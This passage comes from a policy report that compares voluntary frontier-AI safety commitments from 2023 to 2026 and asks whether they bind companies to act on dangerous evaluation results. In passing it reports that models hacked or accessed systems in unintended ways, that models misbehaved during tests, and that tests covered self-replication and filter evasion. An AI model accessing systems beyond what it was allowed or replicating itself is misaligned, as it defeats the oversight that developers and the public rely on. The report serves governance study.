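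The same phrase qualifies the promise to assess risks before and during training. The pledge not to "develop" a dangerous model depends on someone finding the danger during development. A company that first tests for it after training can still decide not to deploy the model, but it has already built a model that someone might steal.

Each company also sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it chose the thresholds, but nobody has to approve them. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore set very different thresholds and both keep their commitments.

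A footnote allows companies to define their thresholds by what a model can do, but also by estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment setting, or other relevant factors. The choice affects how much a test can establish. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A test can show, at least roughly, whether a model has crossed that threshold. If another company sets its threshold at an unacceptable chance of a biological attack with all safeguards in place, the same test score is only one input into an estimate. That company could argue that its filters keep any model below the threshold, however much the model knows about pathogens.

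The second approach makes sense because harm depends on what people can get a model to do in practice, and a capability they can't access may be harmless. But this approach is much harder for outsiders to check. The footnote adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so.

Even a company with a clear capability threshold must make a difficult judgement about residual risk. A safeguard such as a filter does not remove the capability that the test found, so the company has to decide whether the safeguard reduces the risk enough. The commitments contain no method for making this decision, and the words "they assess" leave it to the company that wants to sell the model.

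Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. They don't have to announce a change in advance or wait before relying on it. A company whose model crossed a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, publish an explanation and carry on. The main deterrent is probably that critics would notice and the company would have to defend the change in public.

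The commitments are also open-ended about outside checks. Companies must be transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their models and their compliance, so a company could meet this requirement by stating that no outsiders are involved.

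The Seoul commitments leave much of their content to each company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines what twelve of these frameworks commit companies to and assesses them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement at the White House. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection made the 2023 commitments but did not sign this agreement.

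The companies agreed to four layers of controls, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that "any issues are remediated";
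- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in some respects. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment and includes alignment, so companies must pay attention to what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. They must also "ensure" that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. That is the accord's firmest requirement about a model's behaviour, and it came after a series of incidents in which models had done this.

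However, the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on the two middle questions of the five. None of the four layers includes a threshold or a duty to hold back a model. Companies must promptly fix "issues", but it is unclear whether a high score on a biological test counts as one. It might if the model has no safeguards, but the score might also be what the company expected from a more capable model.

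The auditor's task does not settle what a company must do when an evaluation finds danger. The auditor checks whether controls operate as intended, and the accord leaves it to the company to decide what is intended. If a company's monitoring is supposed to detect dangerous biological knowledge and does so, the auditor could report that the monitoring worked without taking a view on whether the company should release the model.

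*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) recommends a more demanding audit, in which auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify companies' safety claims and compare their systems and practices with "relevant standards". Comparison with an outside standard could show that a company's controls work as planned but are too weak. An auditor who checks only whether the company did what it intended could miss this.

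The accord also has no announced means of enforcement, Duball reported for the privacy association IAPP in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as deliberately light-touch, though a vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

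In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards could in principle include thresholds and required responses, but each company will have its own standards.

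Another voluntary arrangement may matter more, but the administration has kept it confidential. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the White House met with several leading developers in August to discuss a framework under which the government would review frontier models before launch. The framework supports an executive order of 2 June. In September, the advocacy group ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

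In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and noted that even the range of models it covered was an open question. If that description is right, a bad result might block a release in practice, a stronger consequence than any in the accord. But while the framework stays secret, the public can't tell what result would block one, or whether the government applies the same limit to every company.

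### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the White House accord, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies. Canada's list, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, has six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The declaration remains open to others. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and neither includes Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI.

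The declaration lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on, and it covers similar dangers: cyber misuse, misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. Signatories committed to establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The standard format would make companies easier to compare than they have been under the Seoul commitments.

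Its strongest sentence commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This would support a national standard that required developers to withhold a model after a certain result, but it adds very little where no such standard exists.

The paragraph about developers is much more cautious. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". They only "recognize the importance" of internal rules that would require red-teaming and real-time monitoring of new capabilities. This wording would probably let a reluctant company refuse any evaluation.

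The declaration's main new promise is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Such a mechanism could pause or restrict a model without shutting it down completely. Few earlier company promises cover internal use so explicitly. A company that finds a dangerous model will need some way to stop it, but the declaration does not specify when a company must use the mechanism. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open models that people have already downloaded, an important exception for signatories such as Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards but promise nothing specific about it.

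Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration "lacks teeth". That criticism seems fair about what happens after a bad evaluation result, although the common evaluation framework could fill part of the gap if the signatories agree on one.

Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to a further set of principles in December, after a summit with King Charles III. The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) describes ten guidelines for a human-centred approach that also protects the environment. These guidelines set broad aims for AI development rather than a rule about test results.

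### A bad result a week before release

Suppose a company that has signed all of these promises is a week away from releasing a model more powerful than any on the market. Its biology tests now show that the model can give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. The company's safety framework names that capability as a threshold. The model has a filter meant to block dangerous questions, but red-teamers regularly get past it, and the engineers need two months to build a better one.

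Under the 2023 White House commitments, a company that finds danger during the required red-teaming can still release the model on schedule. When it does, it must publish a report describing its safety evaluations, though it may leave out details that would help an attacker. It should also work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies, and protect the model's weights until release.

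***Emerging processes*.** The UK's advice is voluntary. A company following it would inform the government and check whether the mitigations it had agreed in advance were in place. Since the filter doesn't work well enough, the company would delay the launch, build the better filter, assess the remaining risk and report to the government again.

Under the Bletchley statement on testing, a company can launch its model on time even if an evaluation finds danger. The company is responsible for testing the model and finding ways to reduce the risk. If a government institute has also tested the model, officials might share the result with other governments.

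Under the Seoul commitments, the company must follow the process in its framework and may release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold. If testers regularly defeat its filter, an honest assessment would probably lead to a two-month delay. If no filter could work well enough, the company would have to abandon the release. But its managers might argue that few novices would have the skill to get past the filter, or that a real attack would still need a laboratory. If they conclude on those grounds that the risk is acceptable, the commitments allow them to launch.

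Under the 2026 White House accord, the internal team must ensure that any issues are fixed, and the board committee should receive a report. If the company treats the weak filter as an issue, it must repair the filter promptly. The accord does not require it to finish before the launch, and the outside auditor cannot stop the release.

Under the Paris Call, a company can still launch a model after an evaluation finds danger, unless a national standard requires a delay. The company must disclose the model's capabilities and known risks and have a way to restrict or shut it down. It supports an independent evaluation where appropriate. Signatories recognise the value of reporting early signs of serious harm, so the company might also share a warning.

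Only the Seoul commitments could require a company to change its plans, and only if the company itself judges the risk to be too high. That judgment would also depend on how the company had worded its threshold. If its framework defined the threshold in terms of the risk that remains after safeguards, the company might conclude that its model had never reached it.

The result would have even less effect if the company planned to use the model only internally, for example to speed up its own research. The White House commitments of 2023 would not require red-teaming or a public report, because the model would not be released publicly. The company would still have to protect the model's weights and work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities. The Seoul commitments would still cover the model's development. The accord's monitoring and the Paris shutdown mechanism would cover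 its training, and the Paris mechanism would explicitly cover its internal use, but neither text would require the company to stop.

### Was the loose wording justified?

The best argument for loose wording in 2023 was that the science of evaluation was immature. The UK government wrote that many important properties of models had no accepted tests, and that it was unclear how reliable or predictive existing tests were. A fixed limit based on a poor test could have blocked harmless models, or led companies to treat any score below the limit as proof of safety. The government doubted that a predefined set of observations could reliably detect every risk, and suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

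Yet the same document recommends setting cautious thresholds and improving them over time. Poor tests are a good reason not to write a particular score into a commitment meant to last for years, but a much weaker reason to leave out what a company should do when its own test shows that a model has crossed its own limit. Even without better tests, the companies could have promised to delay a release in that situation until an outside evaluator had reviewed the safeguards, and to publish their reasons for going ahead.

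Another reason is speed, since a short voluntary text can take effect long before a law and has fewer details to go out of date. The seven companies made their promises to the White House only two months after Shevlane and colleagues published their proposal, and the White House presented them as a first step towards "binding obligations". In 2026, Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier congressional task force.

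In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) makes a broader case for this approach. Londono sees the 2026 accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. The December deadlines give this view some support, because they show that companies and officials can add details to a vague agreement within a few months. So far, those details cover staff, auditors and meetings, but not what a company must do with a dangerous model.

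Loose wording may also attract more signatories. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord one "that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A strict agreement among a few companies could be worse than a loose one among many if customers moved to companies that had not signed.

The record gives this argument only modest support. The Seoul commitments have the strictest clause on consequences and also the most signatories, 20 companies from countries including China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The 2026 accord is looser and has six signatories, all American. The comparison is rough, because hosts decide whom to invite, and the qualifications in the Seoul text may have persuaded so many companies to sign. Still, a pledge not to deploy an excessively dangerous model did not prevent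 wide agreement.

Critics argue that loose wording leaves companies in charge of decisions that need outside control. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's provisions on auditors and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is still a good one when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

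A company that waits for a bad result before deciding how to respond will make that decision with a launch date approaching and competitors close behind. The UK government recommended specific thresholds partly so that companies could plan their response in advance and act on it at once. A rule also protects the employees who have to report a bad result, because they can point to something their managers have already agreed to.

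Vague promises are also hard to break, so they are hard to enforce even through bad publicity. If a company released a model despite an alarming test result, a journalist could call the decision reckless but could not show that it broke the 2023 White House commitments. Under the Seoul commitments, the journalist could compare the decision with the company's published threshold, although this would help only if the threshold were clear enough to show a breach.

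The case for loose wording was reasonable in July 2023, when few dangerous-capability tests existed and hardly any company had published a threshold. It was much weaker by September 2026, because companies had more than two years of experience with the Seoul commitments and models had become far more capable in biology and hacking. An accord that simply repeated the Seoul pledge would have been stronger than the one the six companies signed.

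### The answers side by side

| Text | Must the developer evaluate? | At which stage? | What is too dangerous? | What must the developer then do? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes, by red-teaming models beyond the existing frontier | For major public releases | No standard | Publish a report; no duty to delay or withhold | Outside experts chosen by the company; readers of the report |
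| *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | Recommended | Before, during and after training, and after deployment | Thresholds that the company sets in advance | Recommended: apply agreed mitigations, or be ready to pause | Recommended: independent evaluators, with reports to governments |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Participants acknowledge a responsibility to test | Before and after deployment | No standard | No specific response | Governments, through external evaluations |
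| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes, by assessing risks and red-teaming; results count "as appropriate" | Before deployment; before and during training "as appropriate" | The company's own thresholds | Continue only if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable; otherwise do not develop or deploy | The company; outsiders "if at all" |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes, by monitoring capabilities and alignment | During training and deployment | No threshold; models must not hack systems in unintended ways | Fix "issues" promptly; no duty to delay or withhold | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
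| Paris Call, November 2026 | Supports outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Across the model's life, under national standards | No common threshold | Have a way to shut the model down; no rule on when to use it | National authorities and independent evaluators, where standards exist |

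## How much of the resemblance can be credited to the research?

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* is the only one of the texts for which there is written proof that researchers helped to shape it. Researchers probably influenced the White House and Seoul commitments too, though perhaps more through tests that some of them had already run on the companies' models than through their papers. It is much harder to show that any of the texts would have been different if Shevlane and colleagues had never published their proposal.

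### An acknowledgement and a footnote

At the end of *Emerging processes*, the UK government thanks nine organisations and four Oxford academics for help that included commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. The nine include the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" has four authors from these three organisations.

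The acknowledgement does not say who suggested what. The Centre for the Governance of AI might have proposed the idea of thresholds or only corrected a draft. The government also showed the document to the AI companies before publishing it, and said that companies already used some of the practices while academics and civil society were still discussing others.

The document also cites "Frontier AI Regulation", the July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, in a footnote to the claim that some training data may make a model's dangerous capabilities worse. None of the document's seven footnotes cites Shevlane and colleagues. The citation proves little more than that officials knew the white paper, so the acknowledgement is better evidence of a link between the research and the UK's advice on evaluations.

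The wording also suggests that the UK government drew on the research. The government says evaluations can "inform better decisions about training, securing, and deploying" models, and Shevlane and colleagues had written that evaluations would be critical for "responsible decisions about model training, deployment, and security". The government also pairs dangerous capabilities with "controllability", as Anderljung and colleagues did, and notes in a footnote that others call this alignment. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but together, in a document that thanks the researchers' employers, they almost certainly are not.

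### The authors and their employers

Of the 21 people who wrote the May 2023 proposal, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made commitments to the White House that July. The proposal also drew on an online discussion and a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations, both held in February 2023. Jade Leung, a co-author who then worked at OpenAI, helped organise the workshop. People at these companies were therefore thinking about such tests well before the White House asked for commitments, and their colleagues could have consulted them about what to offer.

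It is unknown whether anyone who wrote the paper also worked on the commitments. Seven executives attended the July meeting at the White House, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, and none of them co-wrote the paper. That isn't strong evidence against influence, since executives rarely draft such texts themselves. But four of the seven signatories, Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft, had no author on the paper, so authorship cannot explain why they agreed to the same list.

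There were also links on the government side. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote both 2023 papers, spent much of 2022 seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to regulating AI, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. In the United States, Ben Buchanan became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023, midway through the negotiations. Before entering government, he taught at Georgetown University and held a fellowship at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of the nine organisations that the UK government later thanked. He had written a paper on machine learning for policymakers years earlier, while at Harvard, as his interviewer recalled in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

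Such careers show that officials and researchers knew each other's work, but not that the governments got ideas from the 2023 papers, because an official with Buchanan's background could have reached similar conclusions without reading them. An author who took up a post after July 2023 could also have influenced only the later texts.

### How the White House text came about

The evening before Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023, a senior official told reporters which risks worried the administration. The transcript, the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), lists cybersecurity, self-driving vehicles, bias in housing and employment, surveillance, deepfakes and job losses. It does not mention biological weapons or models that copy themselves, but companies promised to test for both eleven weeks later.

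The official's answer helps to separate what the administration probably brought to the July text from what came from elsewhere. It should be read cautiously, because it was given on a press call and the official said that these were only "some of the primary categories". Cybersecurity and bias were on the administration's agenda from the start. So was red-teaming, which the official described as a method that had worked in cybersecurity and that the government wanted to adapt for language models. Watermarks for AI-generated content also came early. FedScoop reports that Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, urged companies at an April meeting about cyber risks to consider them.

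The 2023 papers are an unlikely source for any of these. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the commitments built on two earlier government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

People involved have given short accounts of the negotiations. In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), Buchanan said that the White House called in the chief executives in May to discuss the need for commitments, then worked with the companies until they "came back in July" with the result. CNN's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (2023) describes months of back-and-forth, during which, according to Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, officials pressed for commitments "as robust as possible". Gulf News reported that the White House had its own draft on the eve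 of the announcement and that the companies were acting at its request. These accounts do not establish who first wrote down any particular risk.

CNN adds that the White House sought advice from AI safety and ethics experts outside the industry, but does not name them. If they included anyone who wrote the May proposal, it could have influenced the commitments quite directly. Buchanan did credit outsiders with one commitment, the public reports on each model's testing, which he called "a big idea that came out of civil society". He named no source for the tests themselves.

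### Where did self-replication come from?

Existing concerns among security officials and senators are enough to explain why biological and cyber risks were on the White House list. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien point out that senior cybersecurity officials had warned about attackers using future models, and that two senators had proposed a bill to examine whether AI could help people develop biological weapons. The Centre for the Governance of AI published the article on its own blog and had good reason to mention any influence its researchers had on the list, but the article attributes these two items to the officials' and senators' concerns.

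Self-replication is more revealing because it was mainly a worry of AI safety researchers. Its presence on the list is good evidence that their ideas reached the negotiations, though the ideas may not have come from the May proposal. OpenAI, one of the companies negotiating with the White House, had published the results of ARC's tests on GPT-4 in March 2023. Shevlane and colleagues cite the same tests as early examples of what they were proposing. The proposal and the commitments could therefore resemble each other because both drew on those tests.

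Some details fit this explanation better than direct borrowing. The White House text refers to models that "self-replicate", while the proposal uses the term "self-proliferation". System interaction is on the White House list and was among the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, but it is not on the proposal's list.

Some of the resemblance may also exist because the companies promised what they were already doing. White House officials admitted to CNN that some companies had already put some of the commitments into practice, and most of the companies already did red-teaming internally. CNN reported that the new part was the agreement by all seven to let outside experts test their systems before release.

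But that explanation does not work for self-replication. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta confirmed that it ran no specific test, but said it did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be a precursor. These two companies seem more likely to have accepted a list other people had written than to have described their own practice. Where a company was already testing for self-replication, the practice had come from researchers, as with ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude.

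The White House list would probably have looked much the same without the May proposal, because the dangers in it were already familiar to people who followed the GPT-4 tests. The proposal's main contribution was an argument about how test results should feed into decisions on training and release. Even if the negotiators considered that argument, the White House text doesn't include it. Ee and O'Brien wrote at the time that it was natural to assume red-teaming would inform decisions about release, but that the commitments did not explain how, or even whether senior managers had to see the results.

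### The road to Seoul

That idea appeared in the UK's menu of October 2023 and again in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The UK government co-hosted the Seoul summit, and the commitments closely follow the structure of its menu. The research institutes that had advised the British government probably influenced the commitments through the menu, whether or not any of the institutes saw a draft of the commitments.

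Companies had also been writing such policies themselves. Buchanan said that the Seoul summit had built on Bletchley "in more concrete ways" and mentioned "responsible scaling policies", an early name for safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul commitments. When the UK government announced the summit's results, it said that leading developers would now publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". A company that already had thresholds gave up little by promising to set them, so existing practice is a stronger explanation for Seoul than for the White House text. It only partly competes with the research as an explanation, because staff at some of the same companies had helped to write the 2023 proposal.

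The ministers' statement from Seoul has the most distinctive wording. Its phrase "capability or propensity" matches Shevlane and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of evaluation, and its mention of replicating and adapting resembles the term that ARC's evaluations team had introduced the year before. An official would be unlikely to arrive at both without some exposure to the research, but by May 2024 these terms were common among people working on AI safety, including in government, and a drafter could have picked them up from many places.

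| Text | Influence of the research | Best evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Likely for the researchers' tests; only possible for the May proposal | Self-replication is on the list | The GPT-4 tests came first, and the link from results to decisions is missing |
| *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | Documented | The government thanks research institutes for suggesting practices | No record of who suggested which practice |
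| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Possible | The UK hosted the summit days after publishing its menu | Very general wording, which 28 countries had to accept |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Possible | It calls for tests of harmful capabilities | No distinctive wording or named source |
| Seoul commitments by companies, May 2024 | Likely, mostly through the UK's menu | The same thresholds and mitigations | Some companies already had frameworks |
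| Seoul statement by ministers, May 2024 | Likely | "Capability or propensity", and replication with adaptation | The terms were in wide use by then |

### Did company authors serve their industry?

If researchers employed by AI companies helped write the proposals, and governments then adopted some of their ideas, the industry may have helped design its own oversight. Critics made this complaint about the White House commitments rather than the papers, but it applies at least as well to a proposal with 13 company authors.

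Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, objected that people with a financial stake in AI had been at the forefront of the White House's announcements. Ajunwa said in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that companies should be part of the conversation, "but they should not be leading the conversation". In the same report, Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, argued that established firms like such agreements because these let them shape the rules in their own favour, while newcomers have no say.

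Emily Bender, a linguist at the same university, objected on different grounds. Speaking to Tech Brew (2023), she dismissed the idea of an AI that becomes autonomous and takes over as a "weird fantasy world", and suggested that Nvidia and IBM might have been absent from the first group because they were not "playing that game so much". On this view, warnings about extreme risks advertise the power of the companies' products. Both companies joined the commitments that September, which weakens her explanation for their absence. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, because a company that tests whether its model can design weapons is also telling customers how capable the model is.

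Shevlane and colleagues answered the complaint about who should lead by arguing that frontier developers have access to the most advanced models and technical expertise that others usually lack. Developers are also the most likely to build a dangerous model unintentionally, they argued, which gives them a special responsibility to support this research. Their argument was largely true in early 2023. Hardly anyone outside the companies could study an unreleased model unless a company gave them access, as OpenAI did with ARC, and a proposal written without the developers' expertise might have included tests that nobody could run.

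Companies' special access to their models is a good reason for their researchers to design the tests, but not for companies to decide what happens when a model fails. That decision requires no special access and affects everyone else. The paper does not claim otherwise. It suggests that governments require outside audits and make clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed, and a company that only wanted to avoid oversight would ask for neither. The proposals favor companies most by leaving it vague who decides whether a result is bad enough to act on.

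Companies first committed to the least burdensome part of the proposals. In July 2023 they promised to test their models, while mandatory audits and bans on release appeared only in the papers. This fits Ajunwa's worry, but it also has an innocent explanation, since voluntary commitments cannot make anything mandatory. Menaldo's worry about newcomers fits the 2023 commitments less well, because they covered only models more powerful than any already released, and few start-ups were about to build one. That worry could become more serious if the promises turned into law. Reed told CNN that outside red-teaming would "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation", and large companies with testing teams would find it easier to comply than small ones without them.

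The companies' part in drafting is easier to see in 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for government review of new models, and the three companies sent back joint edits. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies will get the details of the finished version (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Researchers outside the process therefore can't compare it with their own proposals or find out what the companies changed.

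## Have evaluation results changed companies' decisions?

Evaluation results have changed companies' decisions several times since 2025. Mostly, the companies added safeguards or limited who could use a model. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both tightened safeguards because they could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous, though they had not shown that it was. Both also paused some training in 2026 after models misbehaved during tests. No company abandoned a model in any of these cases. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

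### Did companies do the testing they promised?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments by July 2024: the first seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point for an indicator if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the wording described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

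Wang and colleagues give the average score as 54% in their abstract and 53.3% in their results. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The first seven companies to join averaged 69%, although one of them, Inflection, scored 36.7%. The companies that joined in September averaged 44.6%.

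Results were very uneven on the indicators that matter most for dangerous-capability evaluations.

| What a company's documents had to show | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It reports which uses of the model are inappropriate | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk area in the commitments | 2 |
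| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every risk on the list. This fits Transformer's earlier report that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. Every company described its model's capabilities, which is unsurprising because doing so also helps sell the model. Even OpenAI earned no point for reporting its model's limitations.

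A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, because the companies had promised to publish their safety evaluations but not to report publicly on how they met their other commitments. A company that scored zero for red-teaming may have tested its model and said little about it. A zero for reporting is close to evidence of a broken promise, since publishing evaluations was itself a commitment.

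High scores should also be read with caution. The researchers gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many companies earned points for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. And nobody can tell from the scores whether a company would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

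The study also has no indicator for whether a bad result changed a decision, because the commitments did not require that it should. The closest indicator concerns trust and safety teams. Google and Inflection earned that point partly by making safety assessments a step before launch. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, did not earn it.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check in one respect, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework. METR counted twelve companies that had done so. Williams and Freund found the same number in early 2026, Anthropic and 11 others, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Eight of the 20 signatories therefore still had no published framework.

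### How a framework turns a result into an action

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic credited ARC's evaluations team, which had tested GPT-4 for self-proliferation, with originating the approach. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It was meant to work like this:

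1. Anthropic would test its models again after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power, or after three months of other improvements.
2. The tests would leave a safety margin, so that a warning came while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level.
3. If a model reached that level, for example by becoming able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.
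4. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

This is the kind of decision rule that Shevlane and colleagues had left for later. Its main gap was that Anthropic described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what more capable models would require.

The rule was hard to follow even when nothing dangerous had happened. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its record and reported four shortfalls. It had completed its latest evaluations three days late. Some of them had omitted basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject, Anthropic had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin, and in another it had replaced the tests without first updating the policy. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had created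 at most minimal risk, which seems fair for the three-day delay.

Anthropic responded mostly by loosening the rule. The revised policy of October 2024 extended the interval from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. The company would now argue in writing that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. Anthropic argued that fixed tests can miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often to be written into a policy. These are good reasons, but an outsider can check whether a model passed a named test much more easily than whether a company's argument is sound.

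The same revision dropped the requirement for stricter safeguards on a model that reached the original self-replication threshold. Such a model would instead need only more testing, while Anthropic sped up its preparations. The company had concluded that self-replication at that level did not justify ASL-3 safeguards.

### Acting without proof of danger

The policy had its first large effect in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. They also include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

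Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained in a policy review the following year that its models by then passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. In such cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It also wrote that it had developed its increasingly accurate classifiers "in order to comply" with the ASL-3 standard. This is about the strongest available evidence that a framework changed what a company built, although it is the company's own account.

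The threshold affected the safeguards but not the launch. In the same month, when Anthropic first had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, it amended the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from a few employees who might steal the model. This argument is plausible for biological weapons, but the timing of the change gives critics an obvious reason to doubt the rule.

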